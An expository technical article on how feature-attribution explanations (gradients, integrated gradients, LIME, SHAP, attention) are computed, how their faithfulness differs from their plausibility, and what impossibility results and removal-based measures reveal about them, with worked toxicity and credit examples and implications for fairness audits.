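# Faithfulness and plausibility of input-based explanations: how each is measured, and what the gap means for fairness

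## What input-based explanations are, and what it means for them to be faithful or plausible

An input-based explanation explains a single output of a machine-learning model in terms of the parts of the input that influenced it. For a text model, the parts are usually words; for an image model, they are pixels or patches of pixels; for a model that scores loan applications, they are columns of a table, such as income or length of employment. Some explanations give each part a number, called its attribution score. Others give a rationale, which is a subset of the parts that counts as the reason for the output. Researchers also call input-based explanations feature attribution or saliency, and usually display them as heat maps in which high-scoring words or pixels have a stronger colour.

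Developers use such explanations to look for faults in a model, and doctors or loan officers may use them to decide whether to act on a recommendation. The explanations also seem to offer a way to check for discrimination, since they would ideally show whether a hiring model's scores depend on an applicant's gender. All of these uses require an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually used. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person, and an explanation can have either property without the other.

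Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, formally define an attribution method as one that takes a model $f$ and an input $x$ with $d$ features and returns $d$ numbers, each measuring one feature's contribution to the prediction $f(x)$. Most of the difficulty is in defining "contribution". Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, observe that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. A score therefore needs a baseline input $x'$ that represents absence. The baseline may be an all-black picture for an image, or a text with each word's numerical representation replaced by zeros.

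The claim concerns only the model. A high score for income in a lending model means that the output depended on the income figure. It does not show whether people with higher incomes repay more often. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that puts the main methods into one notation, adds that the scores do not show what would happen if someone changed a feature in the real world, without further assumptions about how the data arose.

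### How the methods compute their scores

The gradient is the simplest source of scores. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear image classifier, $S(I) = w \cdot I + b$, where the size of each weight in $w$ gives the importance of the corresponding pixel. Near a given image, a linear function approximates a deep network, and its weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. Simonyan et al. therefore scored each pixel by the absolute value of its derivative, taking the largest value across the colour channels. This needs a single backward pass through the network. For text, where the model represents each word as a vector, Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, describe scoring each word by the length of the gradient with respect to its vector.

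A gradient measures how far the output would move if a feature changed slightly, not how much the feature contributed. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates the difference with a model of someone's capital in ten years, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so new money should go into $x_2$. But if the person has put 100,000 dollars into $x_1$ and 1,000 into $x_2$, then $x_1$ contributes 105,000 dollars and $x_2$ only 10,000. Multiplying each gradient by its input, $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$, gives these contributions. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) justifies the product as a first-order estimate of how setting the input to zero would change the output.

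Both kinds of score break down where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable case, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although nothing else could have produced the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

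$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the rest. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the sum property that papers call completeness or efficiency. In practice, implementations approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line.

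The choice of baseline can change the attributions. Sarpong and Commey take the product $f = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives each feature ½ from the baseline (0, 0), but gives $x_1$ 0 and $x_2$ 1 from the baseline (1, 0). Both answers are correct, since each decomposes a different comparison. The straight-line path from the baseline to the input is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that it is the only path that satisfies symmetry, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove four replacements, each for a restricted class of methods.

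Occlusion removes a feature, runs the model again and records the drop in output, $f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = 0]})$, without using gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and mapped the probability of the correct class for each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made that probability fall sharply, and the network's top label became "tennis ball". *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applies the same idea to text by erasing words and phrases. The results depend on how much is removed at a time. When Ancona and colleagues tried grey patches of several sizes on one image, the map focused on the main subject only with the larger patches. Occlusion can also miss features that are redundant. Suppose a model classifies a review as negative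 whenever it contains "awful" or "dreadful", and a review contains both. Removing either word alone doesn't change the output, so each word scores zero.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes features in random combinations and fits a line to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. For a text, write the document as a list of ones, one for each distinct word. Generate variants by switching random subsets of the words to zero, and run the classifier on each variant $z$. Give each a weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, which shrinks as its distance $D$ from the original grows. Then fit a linear model $g$, with at most $K$ words in it, so as to make the weighted error small:

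$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

Here $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros for the variant $z$, and the coefficients of $g$ are the attribution scores. The procedure needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any model. Ribeiro and colleagues require only "local fidelity", meaning that $g$ should behave like the classifier near this one input. If the classifier is strongly curved even there, there may be no short linear model that fits it well, so they suggest measuring the fit on the sampled variants and showing the user the result.

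Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. Treat the features as players, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. With $F$ for the set of all features, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F| - |S| - 1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

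The bracketed term is the change when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order, so the score is the average change over all orders. In the review with two negative words, whichever word is added first causes the whole change and the other causes none. Each word comes before the other in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit.

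Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on this formula, with $v(S)$ defined as the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$. They prove that, among explanations that add up one effect per feature, only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: the effects and a base value sum to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The number of evaluations needed for an exact calculation doubles with each added feature, so programs estimate the values by sampling. They commonly fill in missing features as if those features were independent of the rest, which can mean running a lending model on an applicant aged 20 with 25 years of employment.

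A list of conditions also doesn't settle which method is right. For the output $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley formula splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective".

Attention weights, by contrast, are part of the model. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, describe how a text classifier usually computes them. The network turns the words into a sequence of internal vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$. A similarity function compares each vector with a query, and a normalising step converts the results into positive weights $\alpha_t$ that sum to one. The prediction then depends on the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. Bastings and Filippova point out that $\alpha_t$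 may not measure the importance of word $t$, because the vector at position $t$ may already contain information from the other words. They add that the weights describe only one point in the computation, whereas gradients and occlusion cover the whole path from input to output. Jain and Wallace concluded that attention does not explain predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on one's definition of explanation.

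Sarpong and Commey compare attribution methods and conclude that all of them depend on assumptions. Each method defines, explicitly or implicitly, what it means for part of the input to be absent and what the input is compared with. A heat map is hard to interpret without this information.

### Two properties and three assumptions

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece on natural-language processing (NLP), defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to humans. Some earlier papers called plausibility "persuasiveness". Others used "fidelity", "accountability", "trustworthiness", "transparency", "robustness" or "descriptive accuracy" for faithfulness or something close to it, and many just wrote "explainability" and assumed faithfulness.

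An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a system may have a second component that learns from human-written explanations to produce a sentence justifying any output the model gives. The sentence will tend to sound right because the component was trained on sentences people wrote, but nothing ties it to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg think plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual grounds.

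Neither definition includes a method of measurement. Nobody has a general account of what a model's "reasoning process" is, so researchers test for properties they believe a faithful explanation must have. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed these tests and identified three underlying assumptions, which they describe without endorsing.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A method is then unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. Sundararajan and colleagues require much the same thing, which they call implementation invariance. The assumption also implies that an explanation that can make predictions, such as LIME's linear model, is unfaithful to the extent that its predictions differ from the model's. Agreement between these predictions is the narrower sense of "fidelity".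 The assumption is doubtful as a general truth, because two programs can compute the same function in different ways, and two models that agree on every example in a test set may disagree elsewhere.

According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation should therefore stay nearly the same when a small change to the input doesn't affect the output. Researchers can test this on images by shifting all the pixel values slightly, but text is harder to test because words can't be changed by such small amounts. A single counterexample counts against an explanation method, but confirming that a method is faithful would require testing a very large number of inputs.

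Heat maps rely on the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. If this is true, deleting the highlighted words should change the output, which is the idea behind removal-based scores of faithfulness. Real networks routinely violate the assumption. In the product $x_1x_2$, for example, neither feature has any effect when the other is zero, and a single number per feature cannot represent that interaction. Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of this result for input times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and two related methods. The scores match the effect of removing features, for every possible subset of them, only if the model behaves linearly, and in that case all five methods agree.

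Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in measuring faithfulness. They reason that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. When people rate an explanation, they are rating its plausibility. The same objection applies to comparing explanations with human-annotated rationales, since annotators mark what a model ought to use, and a good explanation must also account for the model's mistakes.

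Experiments in which explanations help users perform better do not show that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would show what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg also say that when designers call a model inherently interpretable, that claim should be tested.

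People sometimes know what a model uses, for instance when they have built a very small one. They can then check the explanation against what they know about the model, so they don't need to ask whether it looks right to them.

Finally, Jacovi and Goldberg want to stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. Because an explanation simplifies, it will misdescribe what the model did on some inputs. Anyone who looks for a counterexample will therefore find one, and they complain that paper after paper has done this for different methods. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model and task (perhaps adequate for film reviews and poor for question answering) or for a particular region of inputs, but they leave the construction of such measures to others. The proposal seems right for a developer, who can rely on an average. But a person who has been refused a loan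 needs a measure for their single input, because they have only one explanation to go on, and a method that is faithful nine times in ten may have failed on their application.

### A worked example: the toxicity classifier

Consider a classifier that estimates whether an online comment is toxic from two features only: whether the comment contains an identity word, such as the name of a religious group, and whether it contains an insult. It first computes a score, the logit,

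$$\text{logit} = -1 + 2.0 \times (\text{identity word present}) + 0.5 \times (\text{insult present})$$

and then converts it to a probability, $1/(1 + e^{-\text{logit}})$. A comment with both words has a logit of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. Without the insult the probability is 0.73, and without the identity word it is 0.38. With neither, it is 0.27.

The attribution scores for the comment with both words, against a baseline comment with neither, are as follows.

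| Method | Identity word (logit) | Insult (logit) | Identity word (probability) | Insult (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Occlusion | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Shapley values | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

All four methods give the same attributions for the logit because it is linear. Their attributions differ slightly for the probability, which is nonlinear. Integrated gradients and Shapley values each sum to 0.55, the full difference between 0.82 and 0.27, while the other two methods' attributions sum to less. All four give the identity word by far the largest attribution.

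Suppose an explanation highlights the insult. Most readers would accept it, because an insult should make a comment toxic, so the explanation is plausible, but it is unfaithful. An explanation that highlights the identity word is faithful, but many readers will think it is wrong, since naming a religious group isn't offensive. Only the faithful explanation reveals the flaw in the model. If the site removes comments with a probability above 0.5, it will take down harmless comments that mention the group (0.73) and leave up insults that don't (0.38).

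If we swap the two weights, so that the insult counts for 2.0 and the identity word for 0.5, the comment with both words still gets 0.82. A highlight on the insult looks the same as before, but it is now faithful. A reader who sees only the comment, the probability and the highlight cannot tell the two models apart. If identity words and insults always occurred together in the test data, the models would even agree on every test comment.

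A correctly calculated explanation can also hide the fault. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. On a forum where 90 per cent of comments contain the identity word and 10 per cent contain an insult, the scores for our comment are $2.0 \times 0.1 = 0.2$ for the identity word and $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ for the insult. The insult scores higher because it distinguishes this comment more from the average one. These scores are therefore the wrong measure for someone who wants to know whether the model penalises mentions of the group.

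Something like the toxicity case has happened in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. The explanation revealed the shortcut because it included implausible words, which a method tuned to please readers would have left out.

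### Why people confuse the two properties

The toxicity classifier has only three numbers, so anyone can check an explanation of it, but for a network with millions of parameters nobody has the true explanation to compare with. Wang and colleagues describe the problem as an underdetermined system with $d$ unknown scores and one prediction, so infinitely many sets of scores are possible. The sum property does not single out one set. In the toxicity example, any two numbers that add up to 2.5 satisfy it, including 0.5 for the identity word and 2.0 for the insult.

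Testing a method against data is difficult for a related reason. If a heat map highlights the background of a photograph, the method may be wrong, or the model may really be using the background. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate errors in the method from errors in the model or from side effects of altering the image. They note that measuring how much of the attribution falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object is misleading for a picture of a butterfly on a leaf, because the leaf may well be part of the evidence.

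When no correct explanation is known, people judge an explanation by whether it picks out the features they would have used themselves. Ancona and colleagues warn that this favours methods whose output matches the viewer's expectations over methods that reflect the network's behaviour more closely. They use a handwritten zero to show how easily this can happen. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. A blank centre is a sensible clue for a zero, so viewers are likely to prefer integrated gradients. But when the researchers deleted pixels in order of score, starting with the highest, deleting the pixels chosen by occlusion affected the network's output more at first. Integrated gradients had the larger effect only after about 20 pixels.

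Even careful authors have confused faithfulness with plausibility. To support SHAP, Lundberg and Lee compared its scores with credit that people had assigned by hand. In one task, 30 participants considered a sickness score that was 5 when a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 when the patient had both and 0 otherwise; in another, 52 participants divided winnings among three men. SHAP agreed with the participants much better than LIME or DeepLIFT, a method that propagates differences from a reference input back through a network. Jacovi and Goldberg list the paper among those that conflate the two properties. The criticism is fair because the participants supplied their sense of how to share credit, and the result did not depend on any trained neural network. The design was still better than most, because the participants knew the rule that produced the output.

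## Theorems on what attribution scores can reveal about a model

Researchers can use proofs to judge attribution methods without human raters or a network whose workings are already known. The proofs start from properties that a method has by construction and derive what a user can infer from its scores. The most important results concern methods that have both the sum property and linearity. If a model adds up separate functions of its features, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, a linear method gives feature $j$ the score it would have if $f_j$ were the whole model.

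Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, which researchers often cite as reasons to trust the scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone using a method with both properties can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves near the input.

### The same score for a rising and a falling function

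For a model with one feature, every method that satisfies the sum property gives that feature the score $f(x) - f(x')$. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the functions $x$ and $4x - 3x^2$ both get a score of $1 - 0 = 1$. But at the input the slope of $x$ is 1, while the slope of $4x - 3x^2$ is $4 - 6 = -2$, because that function peaks at $x = 2/3$ and then falls. If the output were a credit rating and $x$ the applicant's savings, the applicant could not learn from the score whether saving a little more would raise or lower the rating.

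A score of zero also doesn't show that a feature has no effect. The function $4x - 4x^2$ gets zero at the same input, although its slope there is −4. Two functions can also get different scores where they behave identically. For example, $x$ and $\max(x, 0.5)$ are equal for all inputs above 0.5, yet they score 1 and 0.5. People do draw these mistaken inferences in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure.

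The general theorem treats the user as someone choosing between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with a feature near the input and that it falls. The user may apply any rule at all to the scores. The rule's specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the worst model that fits the hypothesis. For every method with the sum property and linearity, and every rule,

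$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin, fair or weighted, already achieves equality.

The proof generalises the one-feature example. It uses a model that depends on feature $j$ alone and has any chosen behaviour near the input. Linearity and the sum property together imply that the score of $j$ is $f_j(x_j)$ minus the average of $f_j$ over the baseline, and that every other score is zero. Changing $f_j$ away from the input, where the baseline lies, changes this average but not the behaviour near the input, so the score can take any value. A model that rises near the input and one that falls there can therefore have exactly the same scores.

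### Conditions, and what the theorem leaves standing

The construction requires that the feature can vary around the input and that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. An all-black image or an all-zeros row usually meets the second condition, and when the baseline is the training data, a single example outside the neighbourhood is enough. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain functions that behave as required near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized networks of ReLU units, which pass positive values through and turn negative ones to zero, are rich enough. The class of linear models is too limited, and for these models the scores do reveal the behaviour.

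Bilodeau and colleagues prove the theorem for continuous features and say that the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values. It does not cover features with only two values, such as whether a word is present or absent in the toxicity classifier's input. The theorem therefore applies most directly to features such as income or debt, where an applicant wants to know the effect of a modest change.

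The result also concerns the worst case. It rules out a guarantee, but a method might still do well on most of the models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence about the average case, of which the theoretical is the weaker. They consider models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and an input of 1, and state that the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time. Their only condition on the baseline is that the average of $x^n$ lies between ½ and 1, which is not quite enough to ensure this. With $n = 2$, a baseline equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8 gives the wrong sign for 31 per cent of models, but a baseline fixed at 0.8, which also meets the condition, does so for only about 2 per cent.

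The experiments are more persuasive. The researchers trained ten networks on each of five tabular data sets, including one on credit approval, and on each of three image data sets. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction and ran the network on the altered inputs to see whether the output rose with the feature and whether it was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted both answers about as well as chance in almost every case. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but every method was close to chance on images.

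Both methods compare the input with a reference that may be far away. The failure comes from using that comparison to answer a question about small changes, not from an error in computing the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for small enough changes, the question can be answered correctly from the gradient.

For larger changes, they recommend running the model many times. If the output cannot change faster than some known rate, a simple test that samples variants of the input never gives a false positive, and the probability of missing a real dependence shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing ten features by 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. About 20,000 runs detect such a dependence more than 90 per cent of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features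 that vary together, so the approach suits a specific question about a few features better than a general search.

The theorem is about what users can infer from methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP, which satisfy both linearity and completeness (another name for the sum property). Later papers have misstated it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

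### Irrelevant features with high Shapley values

Other counterexamples use features that are either present or absent. Most come from Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, who compare attribution scores with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

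Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). Since the output is 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$, the feature $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is irrelevant. To compute the SHAP scores, treat the four inputs as equally likely. The expected output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only $x_1$ is known, 1.25 when only $x_2$ is known and 1 when both are. The scores are

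$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1.25) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.25 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.25.$$

The feature that settles the output gets nothing, and the irrelevant one gets all the credit.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes how Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature a non-zero score, rank it above a relevant one, and give a relevant feature a score of zero, sometimes all for the same input. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, and *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) adds initial experiments on publicly available classifiers. The theoretical examples use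 exact Shapley values, so better sampling would not remove the problem.

The scores in the two-feature example add up to 0.25, the difference between the output and the average output. Learning that $x_1 = 1$ raises the expected output if $x_2$ is unknown and lowers it by the same amount if $x_2$ is known, so the two effects cancel and $x_1$ gets a score of zero. It is easy to misread this zero as meaning that $x_1$ played no part, and the mistake is serious for someone who wants to know what decided their case.

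*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the failures to the function $v(S)$, which defines the output when only some features are present, and not to Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) and Létoffé and colleagues therefore keep the formula and replace $v$ with a function that draws on the logical definition. Suppose $v(S)$ is 1 if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. In the example, $x_1$ now gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. An irrelevant feature always gets 0, because adding it never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. However, the scores now add up to 1 instead of to a difference in outputs, so they no longer show how far each feature moved the output. This reply comes from the same research group as the criticism, and it hardly defends SHAP, since it discards the function that SHAP uses.

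Sometimes explaining a different output is enough to fix the problem. The site in the toxicity example removes comments with a probability above 0.5, so the identity word alone guarantees removal and the insult is irrelevant to the decision. On the forum where most comments contain the identity word, the insult had the higher SHAP score for the logit, but ordinary SHAP scores for the decision to remove the comment are 0.1 for the identity word and 0 for the insult.

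### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

All of these results concern a single fixed model. Caraker and colleagues ask instead whether a ranking of features survives retraining. They work with global importance, typically the average absolute SHAP score of a feature over a data set, and consider three requirements. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the first has greater global importance in that model. It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. It is complete, in a sense unrelated to the sum property, if it ranks every pair of features without ties.

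Suppose a lender's table contains yearly income and monthly income, the same quantity in different units. Two training runs produce models that make identical predictions for every applicant, but one model uses only the yearly column and the other uses only the monthly column. A faithful ranking must place the column a model uses above the one it ignores. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete ranking must place one column above the other, so a ranking that is both stable and complete is unfaithful to one of the models.

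The general proof is hardly longer and needs only the premise that training can produce two models that rank the pair of features in opposite orders, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. Strong correlation makes this likely but does not ensure it. On a breast-cancer data set, they trained 50 models with XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48 per cent, where the maximum is 50. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, had a flip rate of 2 per cent because one feature was clearly more important. In data from Lending Club, a loan company, an applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 but showed no instability. Training can also be free of randomness, as when XGBoost ran with subsampling switched off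 and gave the same ranking every time on the same data.

The paper's leading example is a credit model that uses annual income and the ratio of debt to income. The introduction states that SHAP can rank each feature first in roughly half of 20 retrainings, so a rejected borrower might be given either as the reason. In the paper's own synthetic test, where the two features had a correlation of 0.99, the order flipped 8 per cent of the time. An even split is the limiting case for features that are exactly interchangeable, and the split for real features will usually be less even.

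Caraker and colleagues also wrote their theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The core impossibility uses no axioms beyond the Rashomon property. Other results rely on up to 16 additional axioms, and for these the Lean check shows only that the conclusions follow from the axioms. One such result is that in gradient boosting, the technique behind XGBoost, if two features have correlation $\rho$, the favoured one gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the other. This result assumes particular formulas for how often the trees split on each feature. At $\rho = 0.9$ the predicted ratio is 5.3, but the split ratios in their experiments were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The convergence result for their remedy, averaging over many models, needs the full set of axioms.

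To measure how common the instability is, they trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public data sets. In 52 of the data sets (68 per cent), at least one pair of correlated features had a flip rate above 10 per cent, meaning that more than a tenth of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order to the majority. The proportion was 35 per cent for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent for those with 20 or more.

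They consider 68 per cent a conservative lower bound, because 20 models would miss about two-thirds of the pairs whose true rate is exactly 10 per cent. But the method can also overestimate instability. They also calculate that a pair with a true rate of 5 per cent has a 7.5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, and a single pair is enough to count a data set as unstable. A table with a hundred such pairs would produce seven or eight false positives on average. The 68 per cent figure is therefore better treated as a rough estimate for benchmark tables than as a minimum.

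The remedy, called DASH, is to train many models and average each feature's importance over them. Interchangeable features then tie, which makes the ranking more stable but incomplete. On synthetic data, averaging over 25 models cut the flip rate from 16–19 per cent to 3–4 per cent. On the tumour measurements, the flip rate was still 30 per cent with 25 models. The reported rate of zero with 50 models is probably because only 50 were available, which left no second average to compare with the first. The paper's formula calls for about 120 models.

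### A model already in use, and the theorem on fairness audits

If a bank has deployed the yearly-income model, the monthly-income model made none of its decisions and has no bearing on whether the bank's explanations are faithful. An explanation that ranks yearly income first is faithful to the deployed model, and anyone who repeats the calculation on that model will get the same answer. Caraker and colleagues agree that such a ranking "is not wrong", only not replicable on a retrained model. Instability across retrained models counts against broader claims, for example when a medical paper uses one model to name the key predictors of a disease.

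An average of attribution scores over many training runs describes what the training procedure tends to produce, and it can be a worse explanation of the deployed model than scores from that model alone. The average would give yearly and monthly income equal scores even if the deployed model uses only one of them.

The same distinction limits the theorem on fairness audits. Caraker and colleagues consider a proxy, such as a postcode that carries information about race, that is strongly correlated with a legitimate feature, such as income bracket, and similar to it in importance. They conclude that an audit of a single model flags the proxy with a probability of about one half, so audits of two separately trained models disagree half the time. The figure of one half requires the two features to have equal average importance. By their own approximation, the less important feature ranks higher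 with probability $\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, $\Delta$ is the gap in average importance and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between training runs. The theorem's conditions allow a gap of $\Delta = \sigma$, at which this probability is 16 per cent.

A more basic limitation is that the audit in the theorem only determines which of the two features ranks higher. A model can depend heavily on postcode even if income ranks slightly above it. An auditor of a deployed model needs to know whether that model uses postcode and how much difference it makes, which doesn't depend on what another training run would have produced. But the theorem is a good reason to repeat the audit after every retraining, because a new model with the same accuracy may rely on postcode where the old one relied on income.

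The result of Bilodeau and colleagues is about a fixed model, so holding the model fixed does not avoid it. Even when SHAP or integrated gradients gives a feature an exact score of zero, the output may still change if that feature changes. An auditor with access to the model can check by changing the feature and running the model again.

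## Measuring faithfulness by changing the input

Researchers usually quantify an explanation's faithfulness by changing the input and running the model again. They remove or alter the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and record how much the model's output changes. If the explanation is faithful, the output should change a lot when those parts are altered and little when other parts are. Nobody has to judge whether the explanation looks right, so the test can't end up measuring plausibility instead. But the result depends on how the model reacts to altered inputs, and there are many ways to alter them.

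### The main measures

Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for an input $x$, usually the probability it gives to the class it predicts. That class stays fixed when the input changes. For a rationale $R$, let $x_{\setminus R}$ be the input without the features in $R$, and $x_R$ the features in $R$ with nothing else. Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced two measures for text in 2020, as part of a benchmark called ERASER that also contains human-annotated rationales:

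$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R)$$

A large comprehensiveness means the score falls sharply without the rationale. A small sufficiency means the rationale alone nearly preserves the score. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a more sufficient rationale gets a lower number.

Many methods return attribution scores instead of a rationale, so someone has to decide how many features to include. DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words in turn and average the results. Such averages go by the name AOPC, area over the perturbation curve, after an earlier measure for images that replaces square patches with random pixels, starting with the most important patch. With $S_k$ for the $k$ highest-scoring features and $L$ for the number of steps,

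$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[s(x) - s(x_{\setminus S_k})\big].$$

An explanation does well if the model's score drops early in the sequence.

AOPC uses only the order of the features. Infidelity also tests the size of the attribution scores $\phi$, by asking whether they predict the change in output. If $I$ is a random perturbation that researchers subtract from the input, then

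$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi \cdot I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big],$$

and lower is better. The result depends on the choice of perturbations, as the toxicity classifier shows. For a comment with an identity word and an insult, the probability falls by 0.44 without the identity word, by 0.09 without the insult and by 0.55 without both. Occlusion gives the two words 0.44 and 0.09, so its infidelity is zero if the perturbations delete one word at a time, while integrated gradients, with 0.44 and 0.11, does slightly worse. If the perturbation deletes both words, the order reverses. The integrated-gradients scores add up to exactly 0.55, and the occlusion scores to 0.53.

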